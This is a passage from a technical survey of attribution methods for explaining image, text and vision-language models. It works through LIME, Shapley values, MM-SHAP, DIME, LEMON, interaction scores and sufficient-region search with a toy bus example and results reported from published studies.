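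This formula links LIME to integrated gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a straight path between the photograph and its replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui summed the integrated gradients over each superpixel and compared the five highest-scoring superpixels with LIME's. The overlap (intersection size divided by union size) was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the large convolutional network InceptionV3. Random choices would overlap by about 0.05. So for smooth models, LIME partly agrees with integrated gradients even though it only queries the model and doesn't use its gradients, but the two agree less as the models get larger.

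Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, carried the analysis over to a text classifier with one layer of attention. For a single head and a long text of distinct words, the weight of a word is approximately

(3/2) × W(αv − α₀v₀)

Here α is the attention that the classification token gives to the word, v is the word's value vector, and W is the final linear layer. α₀ and v₀ are the same quantities after a placeholder token has replaced the word. LIME's weight therefore depends on what the classifier does with a word after attention, which a display of attention weights leaves out. If the final layer maps the word's value vector to nearly zero, the attention to that word has almost no effect on the classifier's score. LIME's weight also depends on the placeholder, because a word that contributes the same as the placeholder gets a weight of zero.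 The formula has no proven counterpart for transformers with many layers.

### Superpixels and their replacements

Different superpixels can produce very different maps for the same prediction. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, compared four ways of dividing scanned documents, using a ResNet-50 that classified them into types such as invoices and forms. They tested Quickshift (the LIME software's default) and SLIC, which both group nearby pixels of similar colour, as well as boxes around lines of text and a plain grid of 4 × 4 cells. For each method, they ran LIME repeatedly and measured the correlation between the region rankings from different runs.

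| Parts | Correlation between runs | R² | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

Fewer parts need fewer samples, which explains much of the difference in stability. The grid was the most stable but did worst on deletion, so stable maps are not necessarily faithful. Quickshift's low deletion area is weak evidence of faithfulness because its insertion area was just as low. The predicted probability was likely close to zero for nearly any partly masked page, whatever the order. Even with text boxes as the parts, the simple model left over 40% of the variation in the outputs unexplained.

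The choice of parts also affected whether LIME exposed a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their class. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. In 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important part. With SLIC, the code was among the top five parts in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC merged the small code with the background around it.

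Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found a similar dependence on the superpixel method in images of malaria-infected blood cells. The overlap between LIME's top superpixel and the human-marked parasite was 0.52 with default Quickshift, 0.89 with tuned Quickshift and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. But they had tuned the methods to maximise this overlap, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

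The replacement colour matters as well. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, divided a photograph of a dog into 11 superpixels. The classifier gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%, and LIME gave the two most important superpixels weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible and the rest filled with their mean colours, the probability was still 77%. Restoring the second raised it by 4 percentage points, to 81%, whereas its LIME weight implies a rise of 30. This was partly because the mean colours left the dog's outline visible. When Sokol and Flach used black instead, the two most likely classes became Siberian husky and chihuahua.

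No single colour solves this. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tested eight rules for choosing a fill colour on a picture that a network had labelled "band-aid", and LIME did not rank the band-aid first under any of them. LIME did rank it first when a generative model filled the gaps with realistic background and the masks extended slightly beyond the superpixels. Without that margin, the generative model could reconstruct an object from the traces left at its edges.

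### Kernel width

The kernel is supposed to make the explanation local. With the software's weighting for images at the default width of 0.25, the surrogate's weights in the bus example become 0.18 for each patch and 0.79 for the word, and its output for the full input is 0.96 instead of 0.9. As the kernel narrows further, only the full input and the three copies with one part missing still affect the fit. The weights then approach the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and 0.8, so LIME loses its advantage over leave-one-out on redundant patches.

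With more superpixels, even the default kernel is hardly local. If an image has 100 superpixels and each has a 50% chance of removal, about 95% of the samples lack between 40 and 60 of them. Almost none of the samples resemble the original photograph, and the surrogate is fitted to the kind of images on which the ResNet showed severe missingness bias.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) found in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that changing the width can reverse a word's apparent effect. In one review, the word "came" had a negative weight (evidence against a positive review) at a width of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2. A reader who sees only one of these explanations can't tell that another width would reverse it. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

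### Number of samples and random seed

Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs on the same input can give different maps. *Green LIME* (2025) identifies this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes a map reproducible, but another seed could still give a different map.

The amount of noise varies with the input and the settings. On the scanned documents of Telnoff and colleagues, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation with each other of 0.975 when the segments came from the 4 × 4 grid, but only 0.432 when they came from Quickshift. On a table of medical measurements, *S-LIME* (2021) repeated an explanation 100 times with 1,000 samples each, and only three features ranked in the top five every time. The paper attributes part of the problem to Lasso, which can select features by chance.

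LIME's explanations are less stable for long texts. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) explained the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples and compared the results with those from the default 5,000. The average similarity was between 82% and 84% on two text datasets and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews, and the differences were greater for longer documents. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) reports that 5,000 samples gave unstable results on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens, and that about 50,000 were necessary, which took several minutes per report. With a vision-language model that needs half a second per run, 50,000 samples would take about seven hours.

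Leave-one-out has no such randomness, which may partly explain why it was more stable in a comparison on BERT. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), small edits to 180 sentences changed LIME's top-ranked word in 74% of cases and leave-one-out's in 59%. Both rates are high, so BERT's sensitivity to wording probably accounts for much of the instability.

The noise can also be mistaken for a real effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much LIME's scores changed after numerical inputs were grouped into a few ranges. The scores changed in all six conditions, but the change was larger than the difference between repeated runs on unchanged data in only two. The paper recommends reporting this run-to-run difference alongside any claim about an explanation, which requires only a few extra runs.

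### The newsgroup and husky experiments

The experiments that made LIME well known date from 2016, before transformers. Ribeiro and colleagues first tested it on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words of any product review, so they knew which words mattered. With 15,000 samples, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed one word at a time had trouble with the decision trees because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

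LIME's best-known text example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of these belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. A second classifier, trained after many such words were removed, was less accurate on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). People without expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, whereas the newsgroup accuracy alone would have misled them.

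Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, and then answered the questions again.

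| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations pointed to the snow, which was the true cause because the experimenters had built it in. However, no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and nearly half of the students had already suspected the snow. Snow is also an easy case for superpixels, because it forms large areas of one colour.

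### The sepia photograph

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a case that LIME cannot explain, in which a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. The tone covers the whole picture, so removing half of the superpixels leaves the other half just as brown. The label may therefore hardly change, and every weight may be close to zero. The same applies to blur, lighting and anything else that the whole picture shares. The software normally highlights the five superpixels with the highest positive weights, however small, so the user could still see five bright regions that have little to do with the label.

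## Shapley values and dividing credit between image and text

When all masked copies count equally, LIME's scores in the bus example are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. They sum to 1.0, although the probability of "red" rises by only 0.8 between the empty input and the full one. The scores and their sum also depend on the kernel width, which the Shapley value does not use. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payment among the players who earned it together. In an attribution map, the players are the inputs and the amount divided is the change in the target output.

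### Adding the inputs in every order

One way to divide credit is to start with the empty input, add the inputs one at a time, and credit each with the change it causes in the model's output. These credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all orders. The toy model has three inputs, which can be added in six orders.

| Order | Patch A | Patch B | Word "colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
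| A, B, word | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, A, word | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A, word, B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, word, A | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| word, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| word, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 |

The three averages sum to 0.8, which is the whole change. For n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs and |S| is the size of the set. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Leave-one-out uses only the orders in which i comes last, and adding one input to an empty picture uses only those in which it comes first. The Shapley value gives every position the same weight.

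Shapley values also give each redundant patch less credit as the number of such patches grows, but the credit falls more slowly than with LIME. If ten patches showed the same red paint, each would score 0.0073, about nine times its LIME score.

### The axioms and what they leave open

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues list as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom:

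- Efficiency: the scores sum to the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one.
- Symmetry: two inputs that have the same effect on every set of other inputs get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the output scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the scores for each.

Linearity is useful for written answers because the log-probability of an answer such as "The bus is red" is a sum with one term per token. An input word's score for the whole answer is therefore the sum of its scores for the individual tokens. Leave-one-out and the equal-weight LIME fit both satisfy every axiom except efficiency.

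Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to a wide class of attribution methods under the name SHAP. The class contains every method that explains an output as a constant plus one score per input. Within it, only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the constant and scores add up to the output, missing inputs score zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its score does not fall. LIME's usual settings violate the first or last property.

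The axioms determine how to divide changes in the output, but f(S), the output when only the inputs in S are present, must be defined separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common definitions. The first replaces the missing inputs with a fixed reference, such as grey. The second averages over replacement values drawn from other data, and the third averages over values that are likely given the visible inputs. The last two give the same Shapley values only if the inputs are independent.

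The choice of fill can change whether an unused input gets credit. Suppose the picture also contains a bus stop sign that the model ignores. The sign scores zero if hidden patches are filled with grey. If they are filled with likely content instead, a visible sign makes the fillings more likely to include a red bus, so the expected output rises and the sign gets a positive score. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with likely fillings, but for practical estimates they assume that inputs are independent, which neighbouring patches of a photograph are not.

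### Kernel SHAP

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of the inputs. Twenty image regions have about a million subsets, and Gemma's 256 visual tokens have about 10⁷⁷. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, with the same kind of regression as LIME, but it replaces LIME's kernel with

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full input, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on both. With all subsets included, the fitted weights are exactly the Shapley values. Other kernels lead to other recognisable solutions, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes.

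The bus example confirms this. With three inputs, the kernel gives each of the six partial copies a weight of ⅓. If each patch gets a, the word must get 0.8 − 2a for the three to sum to 0.8. The squared errors on the six copies then add up to 8a² + (0.8 − 2a)², which is smallest at a = 0.133. This gives the word 0.533, as before.

With more inputs, the kernel gives far more weight to copies that are almost complete or almost empty. For twenty regions, a copy with one region present gets about 49,000 times the weight of a copy with ten. This is the opposite of LIME's default, under which nearly every copy lacks about half of its parts. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that nonlinear effects are attributed quite differently under the two kernels. In the same tests on decision trees, regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than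 averaging over a sample of orders.

Estimating Shapley values still takes a lot of computation for current models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues grouped the image patches into larger regions and used 1,500 masked copies per question as their reference, which took 23 seconds on one graphics card. They also trained a small network to predict the Shapley values from the model's internal states, which took 0.13 seconds. Its results had a correlation of about 0.99 with the reference, but this was for a single score per question that combines all the inputs. The scores of individual patches could be less accurate.

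A more basic objection is that about half of a patch's score comes from pictures in which most of the other inputs are missing, because the Shapley formula gives every size of S the same total weight. These are the pictures for which the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle". More samples do not help, because the error is in the model's outputs. A map can therefore satisfy all four axioms and still mostly describe how the model responds to grey rectangles.

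### Image and text as two players

The players don't have to be single tokens. If the whole image is one player and the question the other, the Shapley values require only four runs: with both, with each alone, and with neither. In the bus example, the outputs are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so each player scores 0.4. But the token scores, summed by modality, give the image 0.267 and the text 0.533. (*Tracing the Evidence* uses two-player values to rescale the scores of image tokens.)

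Both results are correct Shapley values for the same model and picture. They differ because the image's share depends on how finely the image is divided and on how its pieces interact. The next table shows the image's share of the summed token scores when the word is always necessary.

| Number of patches | Any one patch is enough | All patches are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
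| 10 | 9% | 91% |

A statement such as "the model relies 60% on text" is meaningless without the list of players. A low image share may only mean that the evidence in the picture occurs several times.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, show that the video's share of the credit depends heavily on how the scores are summarized. They treated each video frame and each word as a player and estimated the Shapley values from 5,000 subsets per question. They tested the model VideoLLaMA3, with up to 180 frames, on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset. The video's share was 30% when they summed the sizes of the scores, but 14% when they compared the average size per frame with the average per word. Blacking out the whole video lowered accuracy from 70% to 44%, so the video mattered even though a typical frame had little effect.

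### MM-SHAP: shares from token scores

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, examine whether a model uses both the image and the text. The usual test removes the image and measures how much accuracy falls. They consider this misleading because a model may use the image and still answer wrongly, in which case accuracy cannot fall. The test also fails when the task is to decide whether a caption matches an image. If the caption is wrong, a model that correctly answers "no match" will probably give the same answer without the image, so the image will seem irrelevant.

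MM-SHAP therefore ignores whether the answer is right. It estimates a Shapley value φ for every token and computes the share of the text as

T-SHAP = Σ |φ| over text tokens / Σ |φ| over all tokens

The image gets the rest of the credit. Parcalabescu and Frank replaced missing words with a mask token and missing patches with black. They chose the patch size so that image and text had similar numbers of tokens, which meant 16 patches for most pictures. For p tokens, they sampled 2p + 1 subsets, or about 81 for a typical caption and its picture. Processing one image-text pair took two to fifteen seconds, depending on the model.

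They tested CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF, a model that encodes image and text separately and then combines them with cross-attention. The benchmark, VALSE, pairs pictures with correct captions and with captions in which one phrase is wrong. Averaged over the correct captions, the text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for ALBEF, depending on the task each version was last trained for. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or on images, and in these results the answer depends on the model.

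The text share also depends on the input. On ordinary photographs, LXMERT's text share was 35.5% with the right caption and 62.8% with a random one. Accuracy can also change without a similar change in text share. When the counting questions were changed so that the correct numbers were larger than those in the wrong captions, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but its text share stayed at about 47%.

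Because the formula uses absolute values, scores that cancel out still add to a modality's share. If two image patches score 0.3 and −0.3 and the only word scores 0.2, the image has no net effect, but its share is 75%. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this because they want to measure whether tokens are active, whatever the direction of their effect. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues object that such a share cannot show whether an input pulls the model towards the answer it would give without looking. They keep the signs and compare the average score of a text token with that of an image region.

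Signed scores don't give sensible percentages either. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses whole modalities as players and accuracy as the output. For Gemini 2.5 on synthetic data, video scored 0.18, audio −0.07 and text 0.26. Dividing each score by their sum would give 49%, −19% and 70%. Using absolute values instead would give audio 14% of the credit, even though it lowered accuracy. The benchmark omits percentages whenever a score is negative, which seems the better practice.

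Taking absolute values also turns random errors into credit. A patch whose true score is zero will get a small positive or negative estimate from 81 samples, and its absolute value is always positive. Because these errors are all positive once the sign is removed, they do not cancel out over a dataset, although Parcalabescu and Frank argue that sampling errors do. If the image and text had similar numbers of tokens and similar errors, this would pull the shares towards 50%, so CLIP's 50.7% may partly reflect noise. The axioms of efficiency and linearity do not apply to the final percentage either, because they hold for signed scores and not for a ratio of absolute ones.

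### DIME: separating what each input does alone

A share of 50% for each input could mean that image and text contribute independently or that the model needs to combine them. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, separate these cases before computing any map. They write the model's output M for an image v and a text t as

M(v, t) = g₁(v) + g₂(t) + g₁₂(v, t)

and require that g₁₂ average to zero over all images for any fixed text, and over all texts for any fixed image. This makes the interaction term unique. The part that the two inputs contribute separately is

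U(v, t) = average of M over images, with t fixed + average over texts, with v fixed − average over all pairs

and the interaction is M − U. DIME takes the averages over N examples from the dataset, so it combines each of N images with each of N texts. It then runs LIME four times, on the image and on the text, for U and for the interaction.

In one DIME example, LXMERT answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. Ordinary LIME highlights parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME's map for the image alone highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table, which all suggest glass. Its interaction map highlights only the table, the object in the question.

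The split depends on the N examples. Suppose there are two pictures and two questions, and the output is 0.9 for the red bus with the colour question and 0.1 for the other three pairs. The average for the red bus and the average for the colour question are both 0.5, and the overall average is 0.3, so U = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the interaction is 0.2. With ten pictures and ten questions, where the same pair gives 0.9 and all the others give 0.1, U is 0.252 and the interaction is 0.648. The model's output for this pair is the same in both cases, so the size of the interaction is not a fixed property of the prediction.

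Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on a small network that classified pairs of ten-number vectors by the sign of a known formula. The formula was the sum of all the numbers plus the dot product of the two vectors. Over 1,000 pairs, the separate maps correlated at about 0.98 with the correct values, and the interaction maps at about 0.95. Ordinary LIME mixed the two, and its correlations were between 0.63 and 0.70. This is good evidence that the separation works when the true formula is simple.

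The evidence from real models is weaker. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the question about a picture, DIME's image-alone map hardly changed and its interaction map changed a lot. But g₁ by definition doesn't depend on the text, so the stable map mainly confirms that the sampling was adequate. In another test, five people judged whether LXMERT had relied on the image, the text, their interaction or a mixture in 52 cases. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 with LIME to 3.77 with DIME on a five-point scale, and they agreed with each other more. But they always saw LIME first, and higher confidence and agreement don't show that their judgments were correct.

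DIME also requires many model runs. It first runs the model N² times to build the table of combinations, then runs each of LIME's S masked copies N times, once with each example of the other modality. With S = 1,000 and N = 100, the second step takes 100,000 runs to explain one picture. A third modality raises the initial N² to N³. DIME also needs a continuous output from the model, not just a final answer.

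### LEMON: one surrogate for both modalities

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, reduce the cost by fitting a single surrogate model to image and text together. The masking and weighting follow LIME, except that LEMON measures the distance from the original separately for each modality, as the fraction of its parts that are missing, so that an image with many superpixels doesn't dominate. It then chooses the weights β that minimise

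(1/2N) Σ π (y − β₀ − z·β)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τₘ‖βₘ‖₂ + λρ‖β‖₁

The first term is LIME's weighted squared error over N masked copies, where y is the model's output and z marks the parts that are present. The middle term sums a penalty over each modality m. ‖βₘ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of that modality's squared weights, and τₘ corrects for the number of weights. This term tends to keep or drop a whole modality. The last term is the Lasso penalty, which removes individual parts. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and ρ sets the balance between them.

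The same fit gives the importance of each part, |β|, and of each modality, ‖βₘ‖₂. The choice of summary also affects the modalities' shares. With LIME's equal-weight scores for the bus, adding absolute weights gives the image 40% of the total, while LEMON's measure gives it 32%.

Qin and colleagues compared the three methods on questions about photographs from the VQA v2 dataset. They measured faithfulness by the area over the deletion curve, where higher is better, and stability by the rank correlation between repeated runs.

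| Model | Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Queries relative to LEMON | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.279 | 0.920 | 67 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.757 | 0.716 | 35 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.099 | 0.679 | 1 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.412 | 0.554 | 51 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.991 | 0.688 | 20 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.373 | 0.602 | 1 | 20.6 |

LEMON comes close to DIME's faithfulness with far fewer queries. The 35- to 67-fold reduction that Qin and colleagues highlight is for CLIP, and the reduction for LXMERT is 20- to 51-fold. The saving in time is much smaller, only about a quarter compared with MM-SHAP on CLIP. Faithfulness also varied widely between questions. For CLIP, the standard deviation was about 2.8 for both LEMON and DIME, far more than the difference between the two methods.

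The query counts in the LEMON paper may be running totals over the test questions. The paper reports an average of about 96,000 queries for MM-SHAP on CLIP, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank's own design needs about 81 for a typical caption. For each of the three methods, the standard deviation of the count is also about 57% of the mean, as expected for a running total. If the counts are cumulative, the ratios between methods still hold, but the absolute numbers are not the queries needed for a single explanation.

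Qin and colleagues also applied LEMON to a medical model that combines a chest X-ray, clinical text and vital signs. Across 24 cases, the X-ray's average share was 68%, the text's 26% and the vital signs' 6%. The highlighted regions mostly overlapped with the areas that radiologists had marked, which is a measure of plausibility. Because LEMON's surrogate is a weighted sum, it cannot show whether the model's prediction depended on combining the X-ray with the text.

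### Words and patches that matter only together

A method that gives one score per input cannot show whether the effect of an image patch depends on a word. For example, suppose two models each take one patch and one word. The first outputs 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. The second starts at 0.1 and adds 0.4 for each input present. In both models, the patch and the word each have a Shapley value of 0.4, so the attribution maps are identical, even though the patch's effect depends on the word only in the first model.

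The difference appears in a second-order comparison:

Δ = f(both) − f(patch alone) − f(word alone) + f(neither)

This is 0.8 for the first model and 0 for the second. When there are other inputs, Δ depends on which of them are present. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes it for a patch and a word across all sets of the other inputs and combines the results with Shapley-type weights. A positive result means the patch and word contribute more together than separately, while a negative one indicates redundancy or conflict.

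In the bus example, Δ for patch A and the word is 0.8 if patch B is absent and 0 if it is present, for an average of 0.4. For the two patches, Δ is 0 without the word and −0.8 with it, for an average of −0.4. *MultiSHAP* halves these averages. The signs show that each patch needs the word and that the patches can replace each other, which every earlier map of this model missed.

### Explaining CLIP's similarity score

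CLIP is a natural case for interactions because its output, the similarity of a picture and a caption, is about how the two relate. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the surrogate model with a term for every pair of tokens. Their method, FIxLIP, approximates the similarity by

e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

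over the tokens and pairs of tokens that are present. It keeps each token with probability p, independently of the others, and minimises the squared error on the resulting copies. At p = 0.5 every copy counts equally, and the result is known as the Banzhaf interaction index.

For the bus model at p = 0.5, the fit has a constant of 0, a score of 0.2 for each single input, 0.4 for each patch with the word, and −0.4 for the two patches together. Its error is 0.1 on all eight copies, whereas LIME's additive surrogate was off by as much as 0.4. R² rises from 0.73 to 0.93. The remaining error comes from an interaction among all three inputs, which pair terms cannot express. Adding p times an input's pair terms to its single score gives an ordinary map, here 0.2 for each patch and 0.6 for the word, the same as LIME's.

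A higher p also helps avoid unrealistic inputs. At p = 0.7, the average copy keeps 70% of its tokens, so almost empty pictures are rare. However, the scores lose the property called efficiency, meaning that they no longer have to sum to the total change. In deletion tests on CLIP, p = 0.7 was more faithful while at least half of the input remained, and p = 0.3 was more faithful after that. This is a good reason to prefer p = 0.7 for explaining an intact photograph.

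Sampling takes little compute with CLIP because it encodes images and text separately. Encoding a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions takes 2,000 encoder runs, and pairing the results gives a million similarity scores. Baniecki and colleagues found that this pairing made the model runs more than twenty times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. It does not work for models such as VisualBERT or LLaVA, which mix image and text tokens inside the network.

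The number of pairs is also an obstacle. 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs, so FIxLIP may first select the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them. This can discard a token whose positive and negative interactions cancel out. FIxLIP also became less faithful as the number of tokens increased.

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether the explanations distinguished between objects by joining four pictures into one and writing captions that named one to four of the objects. They measured the share of the total interaction that was correctly placed, meaning positive between a word and its own object or negative between the word and the other objects. Random scores would reach 0.25.

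| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (gradient map) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (word–patch pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Single scores are almost bound to fail this test because one heatmap cannot assign different regions to different words. The test also assumes that CLIP matches each word to the right object. One test is not enough to judge a method. XCLIP did best with four objects but poorly on deletion, probably because it leaves out single tokens and pairs within the same modality.

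Interactions can also reveal a mistake that a heatmap would not show. In one picture of a doll hanging between two parking meters, the strongest interaction linked the text token "doll" to a patch with the printed word "dollar". A heatmap could have highlighted the same patch, but it would not have shown which word the patch supported.

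## Searching for a small set of image regions that is enough for the prediction

LIME and Shapley values score every input's contribution to the prediction, but someone may only want to know which parts of the image are enough to produce it. In the bus example, one red patch is enough. Search methods look for such a small set of regions by keeping the question unchanged, hiding parts of the image, and finding a few regions that restore the prediction.

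### Sufficient and necessary regions

Let f(S) be the target output when only the regions in S are visible. Then

sufficiency(S) = f(S)

necessity(S) = f(all regions) − f(all regions except S)

Sufficiency is the output that S can produce alone, and necessity is the loss when S goes missing. In the bus example, with the word "colour" always present, the values are

| Set | Sufficiency | Necessity |
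|---|---|---|
| patch A | 0.9 | 0 |
| patch B | 0.9 | 0 |
| both patches | 0.9 | 0.8 |

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a region that preserves at least 90% of the model's confidence and contains nothing superfluous. Patch A and patch B each meet this definition. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a set complete if it is sufficient and necessary, again with nothing superfluous, so only the two patches together are complete.

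Many images also have more than one sufficient set. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided 5,000 ImageNet images into grids of 7 × 7 patches and used beam search, which develops several promising sets in parallel. For about 80% of the images, a convolutional network needed no more than 20% of the pixels. About 30% had at least two sufficient sets that shared at most one patch. Finding a single sufficient set therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the rest of the image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects as many sets per image as its beam search can find, which seems less misleading than returning only one.

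A sufficient set can stop being sufficient when more of the image becomes visible. In one example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, a classifier labels both the whole image and a small set of its pixels "ladybug". Adding 20 pixels to the small set changes the label to "adolescent newt".

### RISE: averaging over random masks

*RISE* does not search for a set, but later search methods use it as a standard comparison. It hides random parts of the picture many times and scores each pixel by

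Σ f(masked picture i) × Mᵢ(pixel) / (N × average mask value)

where N is the number of masks and Mᵢ(pixel) is 1 if mask i leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it. Apart from the smoothing of the masks, this is the average output over the pictures in which the pixel is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. To make a mask, RISE draws a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount. This avoids sharp edges and doesn't require superpixels.

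If each region of the bus picture is visible half the time, each red patch scores 0.9. A patch of sky scores 0.7, because at least one red patch is visible in three quarters of the masks. Only the difference of 0.2 between these scores is informative. With ten red patches instead of two, this difference almost disappears, as LIME's scores do, and is too small to detect with a few thousand random masks.

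### Greedy region search

*Less is More* (2024) replaced averaging with a search that builds up a set one region at a time:

1. Divide the picture into n regions.
2. Add each region in turn to the set chosen so far, and run the model on the result.
3. Keep the region that raises the score most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every region has a place in the order.

The first round tests n regions, the second n − 1, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 tests, which is O(n²). For 64 regions, that is 2,080 tests, or 4,160 model runs if the score includes both sufficiency and necessity. The regions can be superpixels, square patches or the output of a segmentation model. *Less is More* (2025), a later paper, notes that this choice affects how well the search works.

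If the score is sufficiency alone, greedy search on the bus picture picks one of the two red patches arbitrarily, since either restores 0.9. The other then adds nothing, just like a patch of sky. If necessity is added to the score, the sum is 0.1 for the empty set, 0.9 for one patch and 1.7 for both, so each patch adds 0.8. But this only works for two patches. With three interchangeable patches, the gains are 0.8, 0 and 0.8, so after the first step another red patch again adds no more than a patch of sky.

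The example also violates the condition that would justify greedy search in theory. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of a given size if adding a region never lowers the score and the score is submodular, meaning that a region's gain never grows as the set gets larger. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the sum of sufficiency and necessity cannot be submodular unless each region's gain stays the same whatever the set already contains. Greedy search may still work well on this sum, but the usual guarantee does not apply.

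### EAGLE: greedy search for written answers

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to models that write answers about images. In its method, EAGLE, the user chooses one or more tokens of the answer. The sufficiency score of a set of regions is the sum of those tokens' probabilities when the model is given only that set, along with the question and the earlier answer tokens. The necessity score is the sum of 1 − p over the same tokens when the set is hidden, where p is each token's probability.

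EAGLE needs no access to the model's internals and little memory, but it is slow. It took 436 seconds to explain a caption from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with 22 and 63 seconds for two gradient-based methods. Its maps agreed better with human annotations, though this is evidence only of plausibility. When the target was a single object word, the highest-scoring point was inside that object's box in 78% of cases, compared with 67% for the best alternative.

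Converting the order of the regions into a heatmap is a weak point of EAGLE. It gives the first region the highest value, then lowers the value at each step by the size of the latest gain. In the bus picture, patch A gets 0 and patch B gets −0.8. Adding the sky regions brings no gain, so they also get −0.8. After rescaling, patch A is bright and patch B is as dark as the sky, although patches A and B are interchangeable.

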